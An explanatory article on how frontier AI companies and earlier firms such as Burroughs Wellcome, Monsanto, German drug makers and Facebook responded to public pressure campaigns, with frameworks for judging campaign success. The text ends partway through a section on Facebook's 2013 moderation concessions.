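# How Frontier AI Companies Have Responded to Public Pressure Campaigns

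## Pressure campaigns and how companies respond to them

A pressure campaign is an organised public effort to make a named company do or stop doing something, without relying solely on legislation or lawsuits. Opponents of slavery in eighteenth-century Britain organised boycotts, and the American civil rights movement combined boycotts with sit-ins. Since 2018, campaigners have used similar methods against the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They have asked those companies to drop military contracts, to publish and follow safety rules, and in some cases to stop building more powerful systems. Companies quickly agreed to some demands and did not reply to others. They often changed something, but it is hard to tell whether the campaign was the reason.

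### The companies and the means of pressure

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Seven companies matter most. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, began as specialist laboratories. Google (with its research arm, Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are large listed corporations for which AI is one business among several. Elon Musk founded the seventh, xAI, in 2023. These differences affect how campaigners can put pressure on each company. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing services to governments, and their staff can object to those sales, while OpenAI depends heavily on individual subscribers, who can cancel.

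Campaigners' leverage comes from what they can withhold or disrupt that the company needs, and it differs by tactic. Anyone can stage a protest, but people outside the company usually control nothing it depends on, so protests work mainly through the press. An open letter, which makes a public demand over many signatures, disrupts very little, and its influence depends on who signs it. Fishman and Everson argue that movements can also win concessions through what they call conversation with the holders of power, disputing the common assumption among scholars of social movements that disruption is the main route. If they are right, an open letter may have some effect even when it disrupts nothing.

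Employees have the strongest leverage over AI companies because the companies need their labour, but that leverage lasts only while their skills are scarce. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) credits the early successes of AI researchers' activism to a coherent shared culture and high demand for a limited supply of talent. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year at the time. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power". An employee petition matters because resignations might follow it. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The walkout contributed to the end of forced arbitration, a rule that kept complaints out of court, for full-time staff.

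In a boycott, customers stop buying from a company, but academics have used the tactic too. Belfield recounts that in April 2018, 50 signatories promised to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. Shareholders can also put a proposal to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. In the United States such votes are usually advisory, so a proposal works by embarrassing the board. At Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent, founders hold shares with extra votes and can defeat a proposal that most other investors support. For most of the years since 2018, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so campaigners could not use this tactic against them.

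### A scale of responses

Companies answer campaigns in ways that differ greatly in what they cost and what they bind the company to. Seven terms cover them.

| Response | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Silence | The company makes no public reply |
| Statement | A reply in words that binds the company to nothing |
| Commitment | A public promise about future conduct, which the company may or may not keep |
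| Published framework | A standing written policy, such as a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them |
| Operational change | A change in what the company does: it drops a contract, withdraws a rule or delays a training run |
| Reversal | The company later withdraws or weakens a commitment or an operational change |
| Counter-action | A move against the campaigners, such as dismissal, subpoena or arrest |

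A company can give several of these answers at once, and may well dismiss a petition's organisers in the same month it concedes part of their demand.

Published frameworks are the hardest responses to judge, because a company may write one either to change its conduct or to quiet critics, and the text can look the same in both cases. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule followed 300 large US firms from 1993 to 2009. They argue that firms repeatedly targeted by activists respond defensively, for example by creating a board committee on social responsibility or publishing a report on the subject, but that this process also leaves them more receptive to later challenges. A policy adopted defensively can therefore give the next campaign a commitment to hold the company to.

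### When a campaign deserves credit

Campaigners tend to claim any welcome change as their own, and companies tend to present the same change as something they had planned anyway. Five tests help to decide between them:

1. Match: the change answers the demand, and does not merely touch the same subject.
2. Sequence: the company took the decision after the campaign began. The date of the decision counts here, not the date of the announcement.
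3. Rival causes: no other cause, such as a new law, a lost customer or a competitor's move, explains the change better.
4. Testimony: executives, staff or internal documents attribute the change to the campaign.
5. Durability: the change outlived the attention.

Calder is an invented company that sells face-recognition software to police forces. In March, 400 of its employees sign a petition asking it to end these sales. In June, Calder announces that it will not renew its largest police contract. A trade journal then reports that the police force had already chosen a cheaper supplier in February. A former Calder manager tells a newspaper that the petition "settled the argument" among executives. Two years later, Calder is selling the same software to police through a reseller.

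The evidence that the petition caused the change is weak. Staff asked for an end to all police sales and won a concession on only one contract. The timing of the announcement suggests that the petition had an effect, but the February decision undermines that inference and provides a strong alternative explanation. The manager's testimony supports some influence, and it may mean that the petition stopped Calder from bidding again. The change did not last. The petition probably influenced one decision that was already going the same way.

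Testimony about whether pressure worked needs particular care. Executives have a motive to deny that it did, because admitting it invites more pressure, and a former employee who signed the petition has a motive to say that it did.

The hardest test is ruling out rival causes, which sociologists have argued about for decades. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) examines the sceptics' argument that protest is rare, does its targets little harm, and may arise from the same conditions that produce the change. It uses data on 334 cities in the US South, where Black students in 1960 occupied lunch counters that refused to serve them. After controlling for each city's movement organisations, political climate and economic conditions, it finds that a sit-in greatly increased the probability that a city's lunch counters would desegregate, and that protest in nearby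 cities also increased it.

No one can run that analysis on seven AI companies, so the tests have to be applied case by case. The sit-in results also show how the tests can miss a campaign's influence. Some lunch counters desegregated without any local protest, as business leaders adapted to what was happening elsewhere. An AI company might likewise change its policy because of a campaign against a rival, and a search for petitions naming the company would miss that.

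### Why managers give way

The five tests apply after a change has happened. The political scientist Joseph Luders offers a way to predict one. He studied the same civil rights protests from the side of their targets, starting with businesses in a 2006 article and later adding political authorities. In his account, managers weigh two costs. Disruption costs are the losses a movement causes, such as lost trade, bad publicity or stalled work. Concession costs are the actual or expected losses from giving the movement what it wants.

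Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* summarises four predictions based on the costs of disruption and of concession. A target accommodates a movement when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and resists when the reverse is true. When both costs are high, it vacillates between token concessions, negotiation and repression. When both are low, it conforms to local custom. Luders's *The Calculus of Compromise* (2010) used this reasoning to explain why segregation fell faster in many places than southern white opinion would suggest. Most white southerners preferred segregation, but few gained much from it, so they had little to lose by giving it up.

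The model predicts that AI companies will concede to some demands much more readily than others. A single contract is usually a small part of a large company's revenue, so managers would drop it if valued staff threatened to leave over it. Stopping the training of more capable models would mean giving up the core of the business, so managers would resist that demand unless the disruption were enormous.

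How much a company loses by conceding also depends on what its competitors do. Biggs and Andrews describe how managers of the Woolworths and Kress chain stores in Austin would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared customers would single them out. In Nashville, six stores desegregated at the same time. Similarly, an AI company that commits to a conditional pause promises to stop developing more capable models if every other major developer credibly does the same. The company gives up little by promising this, because it doesn't have to stop until the others do.

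Turner and De Fazio applied the model to the government of Northern Ireland in 1968, and it failed for one important figure. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, stood to lose a lot whether he conceded or resisted, so the model predicted that he would vacillate. Instead he opposed the civil rights movement throughout, and continued for years after losing his cabinet post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should also account for ideology and emotion. The heads of AI companies often hold strong beliefs about the importance of what they are building, so they too may refuse concessions even when they would lose little by making them.

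The other problem is finding evidence of the costs managers perceive, since those are the ones that matter. Luders read internal documents and interviews to identify them. Without such material, it is easy to argue in a circle, taking a company's concession as proof that the disruption was costly.

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, who studies organisations at Northwestern University, examined corporate boycotts reported in major US national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Heavy press coverage of a boycott made the company more likely to give in, and this effect was larger for companies whose reputation had already slipped.

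*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011), a later study of boycotts from the same years, separates market disruption, measured by falls in the share price, from disruption through the media. Large formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more press coverage but had no effect on the initial fall in the share price. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that the sample covered 133 boycotts against 177 firms, and that about 25 per cent of the boycotts led to a concession. Targeted firms lost on average half a per cent of their share price after the announcement, and a further 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. Highly admired firms were unharmed at first but then attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as firms outside *Fortune* magazine's ranking of reputations.

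These figures should be applied to AI with caution, because both samples include only boycotts that reached national newspapers. The success rate for all boycotts is presumably lower than a quarter. "Concession" also covers a wide range of responses. In 2001, for example, Toyota made both an operational change and a commitment when it pulled an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition had called racist and announced a 35 per cent increase in its spending with minority businesses. King has since become less sure that companies should give in. In a Northwestern University account of his research, he suggests that so many groups now target companies that a firm might do better to "wait it out".

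### Forty-three disputes over AI

The boycotts King studied predate modern AI. The most systematic evidence on disputes over AI itself comes from *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a paper for FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, for words such as "protest", "petition", "lawsuit" and "strike", and got 296 results. They added cases from two earlier academic studies and from news coverage, then removed duplicates, which left 87 candidates. Each case needed identifiable challengers who took concrete action and made specific demands of identifiable decision-makers, which excluded manifestos and general online discussion. The researchers stopped when further cases added nothing new, and ended with 43 cases.

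One researcher then coded every case for who challenged whom, over what, how the target responded and the outcome. Two others each recoded half of the cases as a check. The first and second coders disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the second had found sources the first had not, and settled these by discussion.

Pi and colleagues sort the responses into six strategies. Some targets deny responsibility, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Some deny or play down the harm. Others restrict how people can challenge them, as in Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government whose terms bar Google and Amazon from withdrawing service. Many justify the system, as Boris Johnson did when he called the algorithm that marked down British school-leavers in 2020 "robust". Some avoid scrutiny by claiming trade secrets. Others concede a little and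 delay the rest. Idaho, for example, agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that set disabled people's care budgets, and it had still not finished in 2026.

Justification is the most common of the six strategies, appearing in 20 of the 43 cases by the researchers' coding. Concession with delay appears in only five or six. The list also needs a category for silence to cover campaigns about the long-term risks of AI. Pi and colleagues code the responses to a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training, and to a 2025 hunger strike against Anthropic, as "symbolic or no response", which is not one of the six strategies.

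Five factors, in their analysis, shape the outcome:

- how tangible the harm is, and how clearly it traces back to someone;
- whether the challengers form a visible coalition;
- what the institution would lose by giving way, and whether it has an alternative ready;
- whether any court or regulator can enforce a change;
- how the challengers frame the problem.

The third of these is the same as Luders's calculation. Four disputes, including those over the British exam results and a chatbot that gave harmful advice about eating disorders, ended within the year. In each, the harm was immediate and the institution had an easy alternative. The pause letter had thousands of signatures and worldwide coverage, but it concerned harms that had not yet happened and challenged the commercial direction of an entire industry.

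Pi and colleagues go further and argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, so a strong coalition cannot replace enforceable law. Their own cases do not fully support this. After staff protests in 2018, Google declined to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, although no court or regulator forced it to. The five factors also do not include employees' ability to leave, which is central to Belfield's account.

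How quickly a case closed is also a poor guide to whether the campaign succeeded. Thirteen of the 43 cases closed in the year they opened, and in three of those, including the pause letter and the hunger strike, the challengers won nothing of substance. Wins also don't always last. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, but in 2024 voters passed a measure that weakened oversight of police surveillance.

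The study's main limit, which Pi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it relies on public sources and so favours high-profile disputes. Search terms such as "sue" and "lawsuit" probably also skew it towards court cases, although the researchers tried to vary the wording. They chose cases for variety, so the share that succeeded does not show how often campaigns succeed in general. Their method also misses what companies do in private. If managers quietly drop a project after a few engineers object, there is no petition or news report to bring the case into a database. Any history of AI campaigns based on the public record has the same gap, which probably hides some of employees' influence.

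## Campaigns against biotechnology companies, 1989 to 2004

Managers' private decisions about AI rarely become public, but researchers have had decades to reconstruct the decisions that earlier campaigns influenced. Some of the best-studied cases involve drug and biotechnology companies, which campaigners fought between 1989 and 2004 over the price of a medicine and over genetic modification (GM), the direct alteration of an organism's genes.

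### The price of AZT

In 1989 AZT was the only antiviral drug US regulators had approved for AIDS, and it cost the average AIDS patient about $8,000 a year. ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), a protest group that began in New York, demanded that the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, cut the price by at least 25 per cent and subsidise people on low incomes. Activists thought the price especially unfair because the company had neither invented AZT nor discovered that it worked against HIV.

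Patients could hardly boycott the only drug that treated them, so campaigners boycotted Burroughs Wellcome's other products and looked for ways to embarrass the company. Four ACT UP members sealed themselves inside one of its offices with steel plates and telephoned the press, according to Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database. On 5 September 1989 activists met company officials, who refused to lower the drug's price. On 14 September seven members entered the New York Stock Exchange with fake credentials. Peter Staley, a former bond trader, recalls in The Nation's *ACT UP at 20* that they drowned out the opening bell with foghorns. Four days later Burroughs Wellcome cut the price by 20 per cent.

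The company's president, T. E. Haigler, gave a commercial reason for the cut. New trials had shown that AZT also delayed illness in people who carried the virus but did not yet have AIDS, and production had become cheaper. The Los Angeles Times, in *Manufacturer Reduces Price of AZT by 20%*, put the existing market at about 50,000 patients and the possible one at 600,000. At the old price, 50,000 patients would have brought in at most $400 million a year. If all 600,000 took the lowest dose at the new wholesale cost of about $2,200 a year, annual sales would exceed $1.3 billion, so the company could lower the price and still increase its sales if enough new patients took the drug.

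The trial results cannot explain the timing, though, because officials already knew them when they refused on 5 September. Other pressure was building during those two weeks. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, had scheduled hearings on the price, and government lawyers were considering an old law that would have let another firm make the drug more cheaply. In recollections published by the Paul Rudolph Institute, one campaigner complains that ACT UP took almost all the credit for the work of a wide coalition, and describes the Stock Exchange action as "just kind of the last push". The campaign as a whole probably brought the cut forward, but no one can tell how much the Stock Exchange action contributed.

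The price cut fell short of the demand, and Mark Harrington of ACT UP immediately said, "Twenty per cent isn't enough." Burroughs Wellcome had also cut the price by 20 per cent in 1987. Anger at the price also led government officials to begin writing "reasonable price" clauses into the licences for other AIDS drugs developed partly with public money.

### A promise about sterile seeds

Monsanto, an American company that became the leading seller of GM seed, made its best-known concession over a technology it did not yet own. In spring 1998 it announced plans to merge with Delta & Pine Land, a seed company that had patented, jointly with the US Department of Agriculture, a way to make crops produce sterile seed. Farmers who grew such crops would have to buy new seed every year instead of saving it from the harvest. Campaigners called the technology "Terminator" and wanted Monsanto to abandon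 it, chiefly because it could harm farmers in poor countries.

In April 1999 Monsanto promised not to commercialise sterile seed technology until an independent review had finished. In June its board met Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity with a long interest in farming in developing countries. Conway criticised the directors for failing to deal with international concerns about the technology. On 4 October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told Conway in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (1999) that the company was making "a public commitment not to commercialize sterile seed technologies".

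The letter also described how little Monsanto was giving up. The technology was at least five years from any sale and might never work commercially. Monsanto held patents on other methods, which would switch off only the added trait and leave the seed fertile, and Shapiro did not rule out using them. *Terminator Terminated?* (1999), by the campaigners at the ETC Group, welcomed the concession but objected to the continuing work on these other methods. The president of Canada's National Farmers Union told The Western Producer, a farm newspaper, that the news was welcome "in a very small sort of way".

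The evidence that pressure caused the promise is unusually good. The promise matched the central demand and came after 18 months of protest, and Shapiro credited it to "input from you and a wide range of other experts", including farmers. Graham, in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, adds that Monsanto's image and share price were suffering and that the dispute could scare off potential merger partners. He gives most weight to Conway's rebuke. Conway was hard to dismiss as an opponent of biotechnology. In an interview republished by IATP, an American farm-policy institute, he praised modified cotton that had let Chinese growers spray insecticide three times a season instead of 12. Sterile seed has never gone on sale, but the promise deserves only part of the credit because the technology was so far from working.

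### Why pressure on buyers worked

Monsanto conceded very little on the GM crops it was already selling. Its customers were farmers, so shoppers who disliked modified food could boycott supermarkets but not Monsanto itself.

Rachel Schurman, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (2004) that scholars had paid too little attention to the structure of the industry a movement attacks, meaning its economics, organisation and culture. She argues that this structure was a main reason the movement against GM food succeeded in western Europe. *Fighting for the Future of Food*, her 2010 book with the political scientist William Munro, applies the argument to the supply chain, and Mohorčich (2018) summarises it in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*. Seed companies sell to farmers, farmers to grain handlers, handlers to food processors, processors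 to retailers and retailers to shoppers. Each depends on the next for its sales, so a refusal by shoppers affects every seller back to the seed company. Monsanto depended on the processors, but they could buy conventional grain elsewhere.

Pressure had the most effect on European supermarkets. Two decades of mergers had left a few large chains that competed fiercely on the quality of their food, which made them, in Schurman and Munro's words, "both very powerful and very vulnerable". Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, trace the vulnerability to own-brand products. A supermarket that puts its own name on a packet risks being blamed by shoppers for what is inside.

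The supermarket chain Iceland Foods announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand goods, and its rivals followed. Tesco, Britain's biggest retailer, acted after a survey in which one customer in four wanted modified products off the shelves. A shop in a competitive market cannot easily risk losing a quarter of its customers. *Food giants join GM ban* (FWi, 1999) reported that every major British supermarket chain had a policy favouring GM-free ingredients by the end of April 1999.

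The retailers also cooperated, which made it easier to concede. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, France's Carrefour and others formed a consortium to obtain grain that was not genetically modified. As with the six Nashville stores that desegregated together in 1960, no chain had to act alone. Levidow and Bijman write that the companies wanted common standards partly to avoid competing over rival definitions of "non-GM". Most charged shoppers nothing extra. Processors abroad changed too, because farmers outside Europe who wanted to sell to Europe had reason to avoid modified seed.

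Outside events helped the activists. An epidemic of "mad cow disease" in British cattle, which became a national scare in March 1996, had damaged trust in official assurances about food. Several governments were also slowing the approval of new GM crops, and the European Union's approval process halted in 1998. But the modified grain that shops were refusing already had EU safety approval, so the law did not require them to refuse it.

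*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) compares similar movements in Britain and the United States, and finds that the British one effectively closed the national market to modified food while the American one had a negligible effect. *Anti-Genetic Engineering Movement in the U.S. and Britain* (2017), a reader's summary of the article, reports that the four largest grocers made just over a quarter of grocery sales in the United States, against more than 70 per cent in Britain. American activists therefore could not settle the matter by persuading a few grocers. Americans also trusted their regulators more and cared more about price, but two countries are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

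### Potatoes

American companies turned against a modified crop when they sold it directly to consumers under their own brands. Monsanto's NewLeaf potato contained a gene that made it poisonous to the Colorado potato beetle, so farmers could use less pesticide. US farmers planted about 10,000 acres of it in 1996 and 50,000 in 1999, out of roughly a million acres of potatoes.

Large buyers then began to reject modified potatoes. NewLeaf made up about a fifth of the crop at the company of Ronald Offutt, one of the country's biggest growers. He dropped it after Procter & Gamble, which bought his potato flakes for Pringles, asked how long it would take him to switch to supplying only conventional potatoes. Frito-Lay asked its farmers not to plant modified potatoes in 2000, and McDonald's told its french fry suppliers not to use them. According to an article on the legal database vLex, about 60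 per cent of American potatoes become fries or crisps, so a few companies controlled most of the demand. NewLeaf output fell by about 80 per cent in 2000.

According to a press report from the time, republished by IATP, most food executives thought the technology was safe. Restaurant chains told farmers they were worried about campaigns that would portray their fries as genetically modified. The threat of a campaign was enough, so activists did not have to organise a boycott of each company.

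Monsanto stopped selling NewLeaf in 2001. A spokeswoman told Reschke (2001) of *Ontario Farmer* that the company was concentrating on four major crops. Farmers complained about low potato prices and the fee Monsanto charged for the seed (CropChoice, *Monsanto shelves transgenic potatoes*, 2001). The fee may have slowed sales, but acreage had grown fivefold before buyers refused the crop, and it collapsed in the year they refused it. Dave Hammond, who had managed seed operations for Monsanto's potato subsidiary, said that farmers "weren't buying it because their customers wouldn't buy it".

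This change has lasted longer than most. McCain, the frozen-food company, adopted a policy against genetically modified potatoes in 1999 and was still applying it about twenty years later. CBAN, a Canadian group that campaigns against GM food, reports in *Potato* (2025) that modified potatoes were not on sale in Canada in October 2025 and that American farmers grew and sold only a limited amount.

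### Wheat

Monsanto's modified wheat never reached the market, and its most important opponents were farmers. In 1997 the company began field tests of wheat that could survive its weedkiller Roundup, so that growers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. It had already sold them maize, soya and canola with the same property. But American and Canadian growers export much of their wheat, and they feared that Europe and Japan would stop buying it.

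The Canadian Wheat Board marketed the western provinces' crop. Its spokeswoman, Patty Rosher, told Freeze (2001), in *Buyers distrust modified wheat*, that farmers could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year if the introduction of modified wheat went badly. In one year 87 per cent of the board's customers asked for guarantees that their wheat was not modified. The board threatened to sue Monsanto and asked it to withdraw its application for approval in Canada. Monsanto refused, but according to the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service it pledged not to release modified wheat until several conditions it had set were met, including buyers' acceptance and a working system for keeping modified and ordinary grain apart.

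Competition between exporting countries made it unattractive to release genetically modified wheat in only one of them. When Monsanto suggested selling the seed only in the United States, the president of U.S. Wheat Associates, which promotes American wheat exports, objected that Canada would gain "a distinct marketing advantage", The Western Producer reported in *Monsanto floats U.S.-only GM wheat release*. Growers in both countries wanted to avoid being the only ones selling wheat that importers could refuse.

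On 10 May 2004 Monsanto announced that it was "deferring" its genetically modified (GM) wheat until other modified wheats reached the market. It said it had decided this after reviewing its research spending and consulting the wheat industry. The Canadian Wheat Board and the American National Association of Wheat Growers, which supported GM wheat, both thought that market acceptance was the real issue. A Monsanto spokeswoman denied that there had been a consumer revolt. She had a point, since shoppers had never been offered the product and growers had acted on their buyers' stated wishes.

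Giving way cost Monsanto little, since it was spending about $5 million a year on wheat, roughly 1 per cent of its research budget. It also kept the option of returning to the crop by deferring the wheat rather than cancelling it, and its announcement did not mention the applications it had filed with regulators. The Wheat Board asked Monsanto to let those applications lapse, The Western Producer reported in *CWB suggests registration halt on wheat* (2004). The deferral lasted nonetheless, and American farmers were still growing no genetically modified wheat in 2018.

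### Maize and soya

The crops that mattered most to Monsanto kept spreading. Mohorčich cites industry figures showing that farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996, 39.9 million in 1999, when European supermarkets were removing GM products from their shelves, and 185.1 million in 2016. The United States had 39 per cent of the 2016 total, Brazil 27 per cent and Argentina 13 per cent. In 2017 modified seed accounted for 93 per cent of maize and 94 per cent of soya in the United States. Pechlaner, a sociologist who interviewed 25 activists for a study published in 2023, accepts that opposition slowed the technology's growth in the United States, but concludes that "concrete successes have been few".

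Buyers could easily drop NewLeaf, a modified potato, because most potatoes were still conventional. By contrast, half of the American soya crop was grown from modified seed by 2000, and processors used soya in many foods. Much of the world's maize and soya is fed to animals or made into oil and syrup, so shoppers do not see it in what they eat. Even in Europe, most retailers found it harder to exclude modified grain from animal feed than from their own-brand food. Conceding to campaigners was much harder for companies once a crop had spread widely than while it was still rare.

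According to the publisher's summary of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, some of the largest firms responded to protests against biotechnology by cutting their investment in agriculture, narrowing it to a few crops or selling their agricultural divisions.

### Inside the German drug companies

A campaign can also alter investment without winning any public concession. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) studied a German movement that failed by most ordinary measures. During the 1980s, the Green Party, environmentalists, church groups and feminists opposed genetic engineering in medicine, comparing its dangers to those of nuclear power and linking it to Nazi eugenics. They did not trigger a consumer boycott, the main shareholders rejected their resolutions, and workers saw them as a threat to jobs. A 1990 federal law permitted most of what they opposed.

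Weber and colleagues followed six drug companies from 1980 to 1990: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. They ended the study the year before the law took effect because they wanted to see how the movement affected companies directly, before regulation did. They collected 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage and some internal documents, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists. They then traced how each company reached its decisions and compared the six.

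They found that the movement damaged the standing of each company's advocates for the technology. A former head of research recalled that some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them. Executives who backed biotechnology risked looking besieged and distracted, and colleagues who preferred other projects could use the controversy against them.

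The movement also made returns less certain. In Hesse, a Green environment minister, Joschka Fischer, revoked and blocked Hoechst's permits, which a later government restored. Boehringer Mannheim got approval for a plant in conservative Bavaria in a few months, while Hoechst needed four years or more in Frankfurt. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30 per cent, while overspending on development by half cut it by only 10 per cent. Even managers who rejected the activists' arguments had to account for delays.

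The campaigns' effect depended on what else a company could invest in. In the late 1980s, about 62 per cent of BASF's board members had a background in chemicals and 8 per cent in medicine or pharmacology. Boehringer Ingelheim had no chemists on its board, and 65 per cent of its members had a medical background. Executives at the diversified companies compared biotechnology with safer investments in chemicals, while those at the drug specialists saw it as the future of their business. In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to put future biotechnology investment outside Germany, and Bayer set up production in California. These moves scattered the two companies' expertise among distant subsidiaries that worked together badly. Both had been pioneers in biotechnology, but over the 1990s they launched far fewer biotechnology products than Boehringer Ingelheim, Boehringer Mannheim and Schering.

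A weakness of the comparison is that all the diversified companies did badly and the more specialised ones did well, whether or not activists had targeted them heavily. BASF faced only moderate opposition and did no better than Hoechst. Diversification alone might therefore account for much of the difference, so the case for the movement's influence rests mainly on interviews conducted long after the events. Schering's history helps somewhat to separate the two factors. The company was based in Berlin, a centre of the protests, and held back from biotechnology while it was still diversified. After a change of management in 1989 it began to sell its chemical businesses, and the next year it bought two American biotechnology companies, although local opposition continued.

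Luders's model treats a company as a single decision-maker that weighs the cost of disruption against the cost of concession. Weber and colleagues show that a campaign can also work by changing who wins an argument inside the company. Outsiders would have almost no way to see this effect, since the company would not announce it and might keep denouncing the campaigners.

### Did the campaigns block useful products?

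Companies and their supporters objected that activists had kept good products from people who would have benefited. Their best example is the potato. NewLeaf let farmers spray less. According to Fortune (2016), a later potato from the Idaho company Simplot resisted disease, could reduce pesticide spraying by 25 to 45 per cent, and kept longer in cold storage, which would cut waste. The US Department of Agriculture approved it, but McDonald's, one of Simplot's oldest partners, rejected it. In this case, a few buyers' fear of bad publicity deprived willing farmers of a useful crop.

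The objection is weaker for wheat. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, pointed out that the wheat's gene was the same one Monsanto had put in its soya beans, which farmers were already growing widely. That is a good answer to fears about safety, but it does not address the complaint of the growers, who did not want the wheat even though Monsanto meant it to help them. The Wheat Board's chair said in SeedQuest's *Canadian Wheat Board says Monsanto makes "right decision"* (2004) that the wheat offered "few agronomic benefits" and threatened farmers' premium markets.

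In *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies*, Schurman and Munro (2010) argue that companies oversold GM crops, which gave activists an opportunity to attack them. They trace the overselling to genuine excitement among scientists, which managers came to share and turned into aggressive marketing.

In German medicine, companies bore most of the costs. While Hoechst's insulin plant near Frankfurt stood idle, patients could buy genetically engineered drugs made abroad, and few people objected to these imports.

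## Campaigns against social media companies, 2006 to 2025

Campaigners against genetically modified food did best when they could reach a few large buyers. A social media company depends on users, who supply the posts and pay nothing, and on advertisers, who pay to reach those users. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has faced campaigns from both. Parents, civil rights groups and state officials have also pressured it, for long enough to show which concessions lasted.

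### News Feed and Beacon

Late on 5 September 2006 Facebook launched News Feed, a running list of friends' activity on each user's home page. Until then users had to visit profiles one by one to see what had changed. The original team had expected excitement but woke to a mass protest on the site, according to a talk they gave that is described in *How Facebook’s Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company* (Ingram, 2016). Ruchi Sanghvi, one of the team, recalled that about 10 per cent of users threatened to delete their accounts or boycott the service. Harvard's student newspaper counted more than 744,000 members in the main protest group, on a site of just over 9 million (Teller, *Facebook.com News Feeds Cause Dissent*).

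Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, apologised within days, and on 8 September Facebook (2006) announced settings that let users hide particular actions from the feed, such as comments, new friends or the end of a relationship. But Facebook kept the feed. Removing it would have meant giving up what Facebook expected to be its main product, while adding the settings required little of the company. Users also kept using the site, and by 2016 more than 1.5 billion people read the feed every day.

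Facebook's executives came to expect that users would get over their objections. On 6 November 2007 the company launched Beacon, which told a user's friends what that user did on other websites. If someone rented a film from Blockbuster, Blockbuster sent the details to Facebook, which published them unless the user clicked an opt-out button that appeared for a few seconds. MoveOn, a left-leaning American campaign group, started a petition on 20 November, which gathered more than 50,000 names in nine days (Boulton, 2007, *Facebook Lets Users Turn Off Beacon*). Facebook then changed Beacon to publish nothing without the user's approval.

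MoveOn had also asked for a way to switch Beacon off completely, but Chamath Palihapitiya, a Facebook vice president, refused. According to *Facebook Retreats on Online Tracking*, a New York Times report copied to the Infowarrior mailing list, he recalled the News Feed protests and said of users and new features, "After a while, they fall in love with them." Facebook added the switch less than a week later. In Facebook's *Announcement* (2007), Zuckerberg admitted that the company "took too long to decide on the right solution".

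A petition with 50,000 signatures had won more than a protest group with 700,000 members. *Facebook's About-Face on Privacy*, in The Nation, credits MoveOn's leadership and its practical list of reforms. Both probably helped, but Beacon was also easier to attack because it needed other companies to supply the data. The retailer Overstock pulled out on 21 November after about three dozen complaints, and Coca-Cola held back. Beacon was then only two weeks old, and Facebook could survive without it.

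Facebook closed Beacon after complaints and bad press, and the lawsuit often credited with ending the programme made the closure permanent. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Lane v. Facebook* (Hug, 2012), Facebook first added the privacy control and then discontinued Beacon, and nineteen users sued because they were still dissatisfied. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the settlement, also writes in *McCall v. Facebook* that Facebook closed Beacon before the case began. Facebook at first resisted promising to end the programme permanently, and mediation nearly failed on that point. The 2009 settlement included the promise and $9.5 million.

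### Writing to the advertisers, 2013

In May 2013 Women, Action and the Media, an American feminist group, appealed directly to Facebook's advertisers over the site's moderation. Moderators were leaving up pages that joked about rape and photographs of beaten women with mocking captions, while removing pictures of breastfeeding. The group's letter, *An Open Letter to Facebook* (21 May 2013), called on the company to recognise such content as hate speech and to train moderators to remove it and to understand how harassment affects women differently. It also urged users to ask companies whose advertisements appeared beside the content to stop advertising until Facebook acted.

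Supporters sent more than 5,000 emails and 60,000 tweets, according to the organisers' count in The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook cracks down on hate speech against women*. More than a dozen companies withdrew their advertising, including the car maker Nissan. PBS's *Facebook and Twitter Crack Down on Hate Speech* (2013) lists 15, including the soap brand Dove, although Dove's own statement promised only to work with Facebook to keep its advertisements off the pages.

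Facebook first replied that the pages broke no rules. On 28 May, a week after the letter, it conceded that its systems had "failed to work as effectively as we would like" and promised to review its guidelines, retrain moderators and consult women's groups. It also immediately began requiring people who posted crude humour against women to attach their names to it. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said that a "huge percentage" took the content down instead (AFP's *Facebook revamps guidelines after rape protests* (2013)).

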